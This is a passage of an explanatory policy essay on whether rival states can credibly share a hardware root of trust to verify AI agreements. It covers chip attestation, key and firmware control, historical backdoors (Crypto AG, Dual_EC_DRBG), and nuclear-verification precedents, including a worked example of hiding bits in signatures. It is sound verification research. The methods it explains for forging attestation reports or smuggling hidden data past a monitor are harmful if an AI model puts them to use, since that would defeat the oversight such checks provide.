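# Whether rival governments can credibly share a hardware root of trust

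## What is a hardware root of trust, and what would sharing one mean?

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computing device that its other security checks depend on and that nothing else in the device checks. It usually consists of a small circuit, some unchangeable start-up code and, according to the US National Academies' *Glossary* (2025), long-term secrets that let the system attest to its own safety. The glossary entry *roots of trust*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". An Estonian glossary, under *root of trust*, gives the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, which describes a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

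A company buying servers can usually accept that because it has a contract with the chip maker and no particular reason to expect sabotage. Rival governments are in a different position, and the question has become practical for them because some proposed international agreements on AI would use the AI chips themselves to check compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing but also face the most severe security problems, partly because the side doing the checking may not trust the firms that designed and made the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise judges that mutual confidence in existing chips is probably hard to reach.

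One example will serve throughout. State A has a data centre with ten thousand AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. A and its rival, state B, have agreed that neither will train a model above a certain size until the model has passed agreed safety tests. B wants to know which AI workloads the data centre ran. A is willing to show this, but not to hand over its models, data or code. In computer security terms, A is the prover and B is the verifier. Much depends on whether the chips come from a firm in A, in B or somewhere else.

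### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard description. It is published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Suppose B wants an attestation from one accelerator in A's data centre.

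The process starts in the factory with a pair of keys. The chip keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The maker can generate the pair on outside equipment and copy the private key in, or have the chip generate the pair itself. If the maker copies keys in, a state with access to the factory can keep duplicates and sign reports in the chip's name from an ordinary laptop. Generating the key inside the chip removes that opportunity but requires good random numbers. A state that designed the random number generator to produce predictable output can compute the key.

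B still cannot tell whether a public key belongs to a real chip or to a program imitating one. So the chip's maker signs a certificate for the key, called an endorsement, and B stores the maker's public key to check it. A state that controls the maker's signing key can endorse a key it generated itself and forge reports from a chip that does not exist. It can also revoke endorsements so that genuine chips fail B's checks.

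When the chip powers up, it first runs code from read-only memory. That code checks the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and stops if the signature is wrong. The firmware then checks the next layer in the same way. Engineers call this secure boot. Baker and colleagues note that the required approval normally comes from the hardware vendor. Whoever holds the vendor's signing key can therefore give the chip new firmware that copies out data, sends false reports or won't run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this arrangement in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, whose root of trust depends on keys that the maker fuses into the chip.

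Secure boot blocks unapproved software but leaves no record for an outsider, while measured boot creates one. Before each layer hands over control, it computes a hash of the next layer and stores it where later software cannot rewrite it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) explains that measured boot only records and never halts the machine. Its weak point is the first layer, which no earlier layer measures. If that layer's designer made it store the fingerprint of approved software while loading something else, the record would be false even though every later step worked correctly.

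B then sends the chip a question containing a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip must include the nonce in its answer, so A cannot replay an answer from a day when the machine was clean. Controlling this step lets B choose when to ask, but gives it little else. A has a greater advantage because it controls the building. Unless something ties the answer to the right machine, A can pass the question to a compliant chip kept for that purpose while other chips do the forbidden work.

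The chip combines the nonce with its stored measurements and signs the result. Because A has physical possession of the chip, it can try to extract the private key by opening the package, disturbing the power supply or measuring the power draw. With the key, A could sign any number of false reports. If B helped design the chip, it could use any part of the message that A cannot predict to send out stolen data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists random numbers, precise timestamps and chip temperatures among the data that rules would have to limit for this reason.

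Finally, B checks the signature against the chip's public key, the endorsement against the manufacturer's public key, and the measurements against a list of known-good values. The manufacturer usually supplies this list too, and a state that controls it decides which software passes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce the values together by running an approved start-up on equipment that protects both sides' secrets.

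From all this, B learns which software started on the chip, but not which workloads ran afterwards. For that, the measured software has to include a logger that A cannot disable and that signs a record of every job, plus something like a tamper-resistant counter to reveal deleted records. B could then test A's model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs, and learn only whether the model passed. This protection assumes that the manufacturer has added no backdoor and that nobody has compromised the attestation keys, as Hartnell and Battaglia (2024) explain in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance*, a paper about online organisations.

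### The powers to be shared

Sharing a root of trust means sharing, or at least neutralising, all six powers that would let one state corrupt the process above.

| Power | Usual holder | What a hostile holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company and the firms that license circuits to it | Build in a hidden way to forge reports, leak data or stop the chip |
| Manufacture | The chip factory and the packaging firm | Make a chip that departs from an honest design |
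| Keying | The maker | Keep or predict private keys and sign false reports |
| Endorsement | The maker | Certify chips that do not exist, or disown real ones |
| Updating | The maker, which signs firmware | Replace honest software, or withhold a repair |
| Knowledge of flaws | Whoever finds one, including an intelligence agency | Get the effect of the other powers without holding them |

A government can use these powers without owning the firm. A legal order or a well-placed employee may be enough, and governments have already accused one another's suppliers of hiding backdoors. Some of the powers are also harder to share than others. Cryptographers can split a signing key so that several holders must cooperate to use it (a threshold signature), which helps with endorsement and updating, but a factory can't be split this way. Knowledge of a flaw is even harder to share, because a state can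 hold it without anyone else knowing there is something to share. That knowledge also stays useful because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture.

### Two demands on the same chip

A and B credibly share a root of trust if B can believe its reports even when A is trying to cheat, and A can be sure that it gives B nothing beyond the agreed reports and that B cannot turn it off. A device that meets both demands is a mutually trusted device, while one that only one side trusts, usually because that side made it, is a unilaterally trusted device. Cankaya and colleagues set nearly the same requirements for a device that would monitor a data centre's network traffic. They require that the prover cannot hide significant amounts of information in the traffic and that the verifier cannot extract the prover's proprietary information.

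The condition about turning the chip off matters because A's economy, and perhaps its military, may depend on the data centre. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider having each bloc design the security hardware for the other bloc's chips. They think this could work for a tamper-resistant casing, but they reject it for a guarantee processor, a proposed security chip that would monitor an AI accelerator and report on or enforce agreed rules. A deliberate flaw in the processor's licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Ansari makes a similar political point, that many states will not accept one party holding the power to shut chips down remotely.

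A's and B's demands conflict because the chip sits in A's building and reports to B. For B to believe a report, A must be unable to alter the device that produced it, even though A owns the device, powers it and could take it apart. In practice, this requires a sealed component with keys that A cannot read and software that A cannot replace. That component sits beside the models A most wants to protect. A might want to reassure itself by reading the keys or loading its own firmware, but it would do the same things to forge reports.

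Some of this conflict is fairly easy to resolve. B needs the reports to be signed but not encrypted, so A can read each one before it leaves the building and can cap its length. Inspectors can take apart a random sample of chips without exposing the keys of the chips that stay in service. Updates are much harder. A system that only reports doesn't need an off switch, but it does need security repairs, and anyone who can replace its firmware can also disable it. A could use a right to refuse updates to keep a flaw it knows how to exploit, but without that right, someone else can rewrite the software on its chips.

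### How much security is enough?

A shared root of trust probably can't resist every possible attack by a major state, but it may be enough to deter cheating by making detection likely. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced the covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, and suggests that this model fits many political and diplomatic settings. The paper defines a deterrence factor, ε, as the minimum probability that an attempt to cheat will be detected. In its basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. This catches a bad copy half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, all but one of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10.

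The required probability of detection, ε, depends on the stakes. If a government gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if caught, cheating has a negative expected value once ε exceeds G/(G + L). If L is four times G, ε only has to exceed one in five. If a government thinks cheating would give it a decisive lead over its rival, G is very large and ε has to be close to 1.

Random sampling can reach high values of ε with relatively few checks. If A has falsified a fraction p of its records and B checks k of them at random, B finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are.

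That calculation assumes that a check can tell a false record from a true one. If the chip maker is a firm in A and A's government has the endorsement key, the government can forge reports with valid signatures. B could check 3,200 of them, or all of them, without learning that they are false. For such forgeries, ε is zero unless B has evidence from outside the chip, such as inspections, power meters or a defector. Relying on deterrence allows a weaker root, but it doesn't solve the problem of one government holding the key.

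A state that can forge good reports can also forge incriminating ones. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model so that a party that detects cheating also gets a certificate that can persuade outsiders, and nobody can fabricate a certificate against an innocent party. It argues that public exposure deters so strongly that even a small probability of detection, ε, is enough. For A and B, this works only if third countries also believe that neither state could have forged the chip's signature.

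Deterrence also protects B better than it protects A. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in a thousand finished security devices. If an attacker slips a thousand compromised devices into production, testers have a 63% chance of picking at least one. If the attacker slips in only one, the chance is 0.1%. Large-scale secret training needs many chips, so sampling has a reasonable chance of detecting it. But stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie note, and a later penalty does not undo the theft.

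## Why might no chip from one state's firms satisfy its rivals?

If the accelerators in A's data centre come from a firm in A, B has to worry that A's government can forge their reports. If they come from a firm in B, A has to worry that B can copy its models or switch the chips off. Changing supplier only changes which government has to worry. The argument that this rules out a shared root of trust has four premises:

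1. The firm that makes a chip can hide a flaw in it or misuse its keys.
2. The firm's government can compel the firm to do so, or recruit people who will.
3. A rival government cannot rule out that this has happened.
4. The stakes of an AI agreement are high enough that the rival should assume the worst.

Therefore, no chip from one state's firms can satisfy that state's rivals.

This conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that such a chip can never serve as a shared root of trust, whatever other safeguards surround it. The weak version is that a rival can't rely on such a chip alone, but might still use it alongside inspectors, power meters or a second device. The strong version requires much stronger forms of premises 3 and 4, namely that no method of checking could ever give the rival enough confidence and that no remaining risk is tolerable. The weak version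 requires only that the rival can't establish that the chip is trustworthy from the chip's own reports and the maker's assurances.

### Have makers and governments done this before?

The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments. In *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (2020), Washington Post reporter Greg Miller used internal CIA and German histories to show that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the firm in 1970. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. More than 120 countries bought the firm's equipment, and the US National Security Agency helped rig the ciphers so the owners could read customers' messages. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. In November 2020, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body concluded that Swiss intelligence had known since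 1993 that foreign agencies owned the firm.

Most of the firm's staff did not know. According to Miller, the chief executive dismissed an engineer who had been repairing weaknesses in Syria's machines in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. So a government may need only a few people inside a firm to compromise its products, and buying from a neutral country may offer little protection. The Soviet Union and China, the two governments with the most to lose, never bought the machines because they rightly suspected the firm's Western ties.

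In April 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls, and announced that the government would be able to decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each held half of a copy. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Splitting the key offered foreigners little protection because both agencies belonged to the same government.

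The scheme also failed to guarantee the access it was designed to give investigators. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed in order to identify the chip and recover the key for the call. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge this field and then encrypt calls that investigators could not read. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so a random value would pass about once in 65,536 attempts.

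The US government abandoned the Clipper plan within a few years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and that US companies lost business. Clipper proves that a government will ask for built-in access, but not that a government secretly put such access into other chips.

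Dual_EC_DRBG is the most technically relevant case, because a chip that generates its own keys depends on random numbers. NIST published this random number generator in a 2006 standard, and the NSA had promoted it. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy on such a curve, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. At each step, the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, then uses the x-coordinate of sP as the next s.

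Whoever chose the points P and Q could have picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person could reconstruct sQ from the generator's output and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result gives the next secret number, and therefore all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each coordinate, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and check which one predicts the next output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, presented this attack in August 2007 but did not claim that anyone knew d.

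In September 2013, The New York Times reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm a deliberate backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from its draft recommendations in April 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The mathematics of the attack is proven, and the evidence strongly suggests that the NSA has d, the secret number the attack requires, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that it does.

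B could examine every circuit in a chip containing this generator, find that each one matched the published standard, and still not know whether A held d. This supports premise 3, at least for checks that only compare a chip with its design. But this particular danger arose because one party chose Q, and it would disappear if A and B produced Q together by a method that neither could steer. The case therefore supports the weak conclusion more than the strong one.

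A later incident shows how a rival can take over a weakness of this kind. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway found that someone had replaced Juniper's value of Q in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new value decrypt customers' traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government.

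### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The most recent case, so far only an allegation, concerns AI chips themselves. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20, an accelerator the company had designed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed US AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that it invoked China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, and asked for "relevant proof materials".

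Nvidia denied that its chips have any backdoor that would give someone remote access or control. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited Clipper as a warning. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this. The Chinese regulator also had reasons to make the accusation, which came about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, when Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor.

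The dispute shows how hard premise 3 is to overcome. Nvidia would issue the same denial whether or not a backdoor existed, and it is unclear what document could prove there isn't one. In December 2025, when Washington agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Asia Times reported that some observers thought Beijing cared less about location tracking than about whether anyone could independently verify the "no kill switch" assurance. Jin Mei, a writer in Guangdong, argued that Nvidia's word was not enough.

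In Crypto AG, Clipper, Dual_EC_DRBG and the H20 dispute, customers feared that a foreign supplier would spy on them or control their equipment. A would have the same fear about chips from B, while B would fear that chips from A would falsely report what A is doing. There are far fewer precedents for B's problem, probably because governments have seldom relied on a rival's chip to report on that rival. The closest well-known example is commercial. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software had recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they were running. Volkswagen made the product being tested and had an incentive to deceive the tester, as A would if it made the chips used in its own data centre.

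### Can a government force a chip firm to help?

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. The Cybersecurity Law of the same year requires network operators to give the security agencies technical support. In 2018, Huawei sent US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that these laws did not authorise the government to order equipment makers to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, a US scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the legal text matters less than whether a Chinese company could refuse the government in practice. That seems right here, because a rival government needs to know what the chipmaker's government can do, and a legal limit that no court will enforce against that government offers little reassurance.

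American firms have more room to refuse, but US law doesn't remove the worry either. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple would have had to write firmware that removed the limits on guessing the passcode, then sign it so the phone would accept it. A rival would fear almost exactly this power over updates. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after an outside party unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Meanwhile, a judge in New York had rejected a related request.

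Governments can also use surveillance law to compel firms to help them. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as Congress amended it in April 2024, covered communications providers and other service providers with access to equipment used to transmit or store communications. The government could direct them to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, usually in secret. A firm that only designs and sells chips may well fall outside this law, but one that also runs a cloud service is more likely to be covered.

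Premise 2 doesn't depend on any of these laws being as broad as a rival fears. Crypto AG's owners needed no court order, and RSA was allegedly paid under a contract. Legal protections still help by making large-scale coercion slower and more likely to become public, since a company with good lawyers can fight an order publicly, as Apple did. But a foreign government would struggle to base a treaty on these protections, because it can't tell a company that never received an order from one that obeyed an order.

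### US proposals to locate exported chips

Washington has also been considering openly compelling firms, by letting them export advanced AI chips only if someone can check where the chips go. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China. According to CSIS, the original bill required location checks within 180 days and a study of further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance, but did not require an off switch.

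Later versions allowed several methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by US companies that control the chips, and location checks by "ping" as alternatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text, quoted at length in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among such methods and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman points out that the audits only have to be "periodic". If the owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move the chips back in time.

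A ping check works like the nonce exchange in attestation, except that a server at a known place also times the chip's signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the signer is at most 150 kilometres away. CSIS reports critics' concern that smugglers could fool the check with proxies or artificial delays, but a delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would need a copy of the signing key or a way to get a genuine chip near the server to answer. CSIS puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers.

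The industry has disputed whether the checks are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Independent experts had told Reuters in May 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology.

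The proposals are close to becoming law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House text released on 8 December would add new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on that text within days.

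None of this proves that the H20 had a backdoor. A declared location check is much less dangerous than a hidden off switch, and it needn't reveal anything about a customer's models. Still, requiring one would strengthen premise 2 considerably, since Congress would be making US firms help check on foreign customers, in some cases through the chip's own firmware. Foster wants to go further, and Newsroom America reports that he plans a bill under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, verified before it could connect. Whoever issued the licences could stop a chip from operating by withholding its licence. A Chinese official deciding whether to accept a US root of trust would have to consider both what the chip does now and what Congress might later require.

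### China's separate standards and purchasing rules

China began building its own roots of trust long before the H20 dispute. The international design is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and software measurements. In 2007, China's cryptography regulator published a specification for a domestic equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses Chinese algorithms for encryption, hashing and signatures. The current TPM standard also supports these algorithms, which helps the two kinds of equipment work together but doesn't determine who makes a particular module or who holds the key that endorses it.

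A Chinese national standard from 2021 describes a Trusted Platform Control Module that starts before the computer's main processor and checks the first firmware itself. With an ordinary TPM, the processor runs the first code and sends its measurement to the module, so a malicious processor could send a false one. The Chinese design removes some of this dependence on a foreign processor, but it can't reveal a trojan in the processor's circuits, because the approved firmware still runs on those circuits.

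Purchasing rules reflect the same suspicion more bluntly. In December 2023, a Chinese state testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" processors, all from Chinese firms, and the Financial Times reported in March 2024 that government buyers were to phase out Intel and AMD processors. StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips* notes that China also banned the US memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure. Relying on two unnamed sources, Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that in autumn 2025 officials told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

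The United States does much the same. A law passed in December 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese makers, starting in December 2027. Such rules also protect domestic industries, so they are imperfect evidence of fear. But they suggest that neither government would readily accept the other's chip as the sole basis for an agreement.

### How well do the replies work?

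One objection is that states already run important systems on rivals' chips. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement and planning documents found that, even after the 2025 guidance, computing projects worth over $3 billion were tied to restricted Nvidia processors. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the buyers included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities, although the total covers plans as well as completed installations.

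Governments do not always assume the worst about a rival's chips when they would lose a lot by going without them. This is an objection to premise 4, and I expect any defender of the strong conclusion to struggle with it. A buyer can also limit the danger by keeping the machines off the internet and monitoring what leaves the building. State A could do this with chips from State B, reading every report before it goes out.

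B has no comparable protection when the chips come from A. Ordinary buyers need a foreign chip to compute correctly, which they can test, whereas B would need A's chip to report accurately on A. Everyday reliance on foreign chips therefore weakens the strong conclusion mainly where the verifier's side made the chip, and it doesn't affect the weak conclusion.

Another reply is that a vendor caught cheating would lose its market. This is an objection to premise 2, because a firm with a lot to lose will resist its government, and a government that values the firm may not ask it to cheat. The fear of lost sales is real. CSIS mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the US F-35 fighter, partly over American control through its software.

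Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. After the publicity, at least half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled contracts, according to Miller, but Iran soon resumed buying, and the firm kept operating for another quarter of a century.

The threat of lost sales also weakens as rivals stop trading. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating and L is the loss from being caught. That is one in five when L is four times G, but four in five if the firm has already lost most of the rival's market and L has fallen to a quarter of G. ChinaTechNews reports that Nvidia's filings describe the company as effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, and a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new defence bill would ban exports of its Blackwell chips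 to China for 18 months. Market discipline probably deters backdoors that would affect every customer, but it is a poor defence against a flaw that a government plans to use once, against one rival, in a crisis.

Suspicion also varies with how a chip is used. Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Some Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times favoured a "twin track", with Nvidia's H200 for training models and Chinese chips for running them. This again counts against premise 4, and it refutes any claim that rivals must reject each other's chips for every purpose.

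A state verifying a treaty has more reason to distrust a rival's chip than most commercial buyers do. A company that buys a compromised chip may lose some data, but a state that relies on one to verify an AI agreement may miss a rival's secret attempt to gain a decisive lead. The risk is lower for some treaty tasks. A rival's chip might be good enough to help count declared accelerators if inspectors can also count them by hand, but not good enough to certify alone that no forbidden training took place.

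None of these replies is an objection to premise 3. To weaken it, rivals would need evidence about the chip that doesn't come from its maker. Inspecting samples could supply some, though it can miss a well-hidden trojan. Replacing the vendor's keys could remove one way to forge reports, but any flaws in the circuits would remain. The strong conclusion holds only if these measures, even combined, leave too much risk for any useful task. The historical cases don't establish that, but they do make the weak conclusion very hard to reject. Crypto AG's customers had the maker's assurances and working machines, and for decades they couldn't learn from either who else was reading their messages.

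## What happened when nuclear rivals tried to build equipment both could trust?

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for a shared root of trust. Since about 1970, engineers have tried to design measuring equipment that sits in one state and reports to another, assuming that each state will try to cheat. They found good ways to prove that nobody had altered a report after the equipment made it. Proving that the equipment itself had not been rigged was much harder, and no pair of rivals has yet accepted a device for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead.

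### Sensors that the host could read but not forge

In arms control, the host is the state that lets the equipment in, and the monitor, or inspector, is the state that wants the data. The host corresponds to A, the prover, and the monitor to B, the verifier.

Some of the earliest work concerned seismometers for detecting secret nuclear tests. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a design in which engineers would put the sensors in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole at the host country's test site and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would then register any attempt to dig them out. The monitoring country also needed to know that the host hadn't changed the data in transit, and the host wanted to read everything the foreign equipment sent.

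Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), he explains why ordinary ciphers were a poor fit. They use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that had the key in advance could forge reports. The host would therefore get the key only after each message had gone out, and would have to trust the sensor until then. Public-key cryptography removed this delay. The sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host holds a matching key that can decrypt but not encrypt, so it can read each message before forwarding it. The monitor recognises a genuine report by an agreed pattern in the decrypted text. In Simmons's example, the pattern is 16 zeros after a 48-bit report. A random forgery would match it about once in 65,536 attempts.

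The two sides still had to decide who should know the sensor's secret key. If the monitor had a copy, the host could dismiss an incriminating report as the monitor's forgery. Anderson adds that a state could disown a signed report by claiming that the official responsible had defected. The package therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Whoever built the package might also have hidden something inside, so under several proposals, one side would build a batch and the other would take apart a sample.

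Simmons went further in a 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He linked two or more authentication channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. A forgery would then require all the parties to collude, and outside countries could check the data too. Simmons assumed that a working measurement system existed and that cheating could happen only in the handling of its data, and he concluded that "a complete technical solution is in hand". In A's data centre, the equivalent assumption is that the chip accurately records its own workload, which is most of what B doubts.

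For seismometers, the assumption is fairly safe. A large explosion also shakes instruments outside the host's territory, so the monitor can compare readings, and seismic data reveals few of the host's secrets. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia paper, recommended public-key authentication at every critical station in the treaty's worldwide network.

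*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes a device called the Red Box for handling sensor data that may contain secrets. It would sign the data but still let the host review and redact them without making the monitor doubt their authenticity. This works if the host can remove its secrets and leave the evidence, but in a warhead measurement the same numbers are both, so redacting the secrets would also remove the evidence.

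### How a signature can carry hidden bits

Letting the host read every message did not protect it completely either. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a scheme in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles (100, according to Anderson) in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move the missiles around at random, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would send a single signed bit, "missile" or "no missile", to Moscow through a US facility. The Soviets could verify the signatures, which the Americans couldn't forge.

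Simmons discovered that a valid signature could carry extra information the Americans would not see. Ten hidden bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify one silo in the field and so help plan a first strike.

His 1985 paper shows how to hide the bits in a signature scheme invented by Taher ElGamal. Here it is with numbers small enough to check by hand. The public values are a prime, p = 11, and a base, w = 2. The sensor has a secret key, u = 2, and a public key, k = w^u = 4. To sign a message m, the sensor does three things:

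1. It picks a number r that shares no factor with p − 1 = 10.
2. It computes x = w^r, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.
3. It finds the y for which ux + ry and m leave the same remainder after division by 10.

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by testing whether k^x · x^y and w^m leave the same remainder when divided by 11. For the message m = 5, which means "missile", the sensor has four choices of r, and each gives a different valid signature.

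| Sensor's choice of r | Signature (x, y) | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 00 |
| 3 | (8, 3) | 01 |
| 7 | (7, 3) | 10 |
| 9 | (6, 7) | 11 |

All four pass the test, with a remainder of 10 on both sides. The Americans see only a correct signature on the word "missile". If Moscow knows u, it can recover r by dividing m − ux by y, again using remainders after division by 10. For the signature (7, 3), m − ux is 5 − 14 = −9, which is equivalent to 1. Dividing 1 by 3 gives 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1. So r was 7 and the hidden bits are 10. Each report carries two hidden bits, so five reports carry ten.

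The Americans could find r by trial and error with numbers this small, but not with realistic ones. The choices of r would not look odd either, since an honest sensor is supposed to choose r at random. Simmons showed that detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the cryptography. By 1998, he estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

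Generating the key u inside the sealed package doesn't solve this, even though Moscow then doesn't know it. Anderson describes a cruder method for a related signature scheme, in which the sensor tries random numbers until certain agreed digits of the signature match the hidden message. Hiding ten bits takes about a thousand attempts, and an accomplice can read them without any key. His remedy is a scheme that leaves the signer no random choice, such as RSA in its basic form.

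The history is less certain than the mathematics. The cryptography author Klaus Schmeh reports on ScienceBlogs (2018) that a reader doubted Simmons's account of the treaty background, and suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. Schmeh also reports that the National Security Agency thought the trick would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. Neither government ever used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

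A chip made by B's side could use the same trick in its attestations. Many devices sign them with ECDSA, a relative of ElGamal's scheme that also needs a fresh random number for each signature. Even if B's side promised to choose these numbers by a fixed rule, A couldn't check that without the private key. A would do better to insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

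### A detector that answers only yes or no

Warheads are a harder case than seismometers or silos because the inspector has to measure the secret itself. A warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons that depend on its materials and their arrangement. Measuring them can confirm that an object is a warhead, but it can also help an inspector work out its design. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* says the host has to show that the material matches its declaration without revealing any classified characteristics.

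The usual answer is an information barrier, which processes the detector's readings internally and displays only pass or fail. It can test for agreed attributes, such as the presence of plutonium above a certain mass, or compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as a real warhead. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg and Alexander Glaser of Princeton explain that the host must certify the device, making sure no secrets can leak out, while the inspector must authenticate it, making sure the displayed result reflects a true measurement and the host has no hidden switch.

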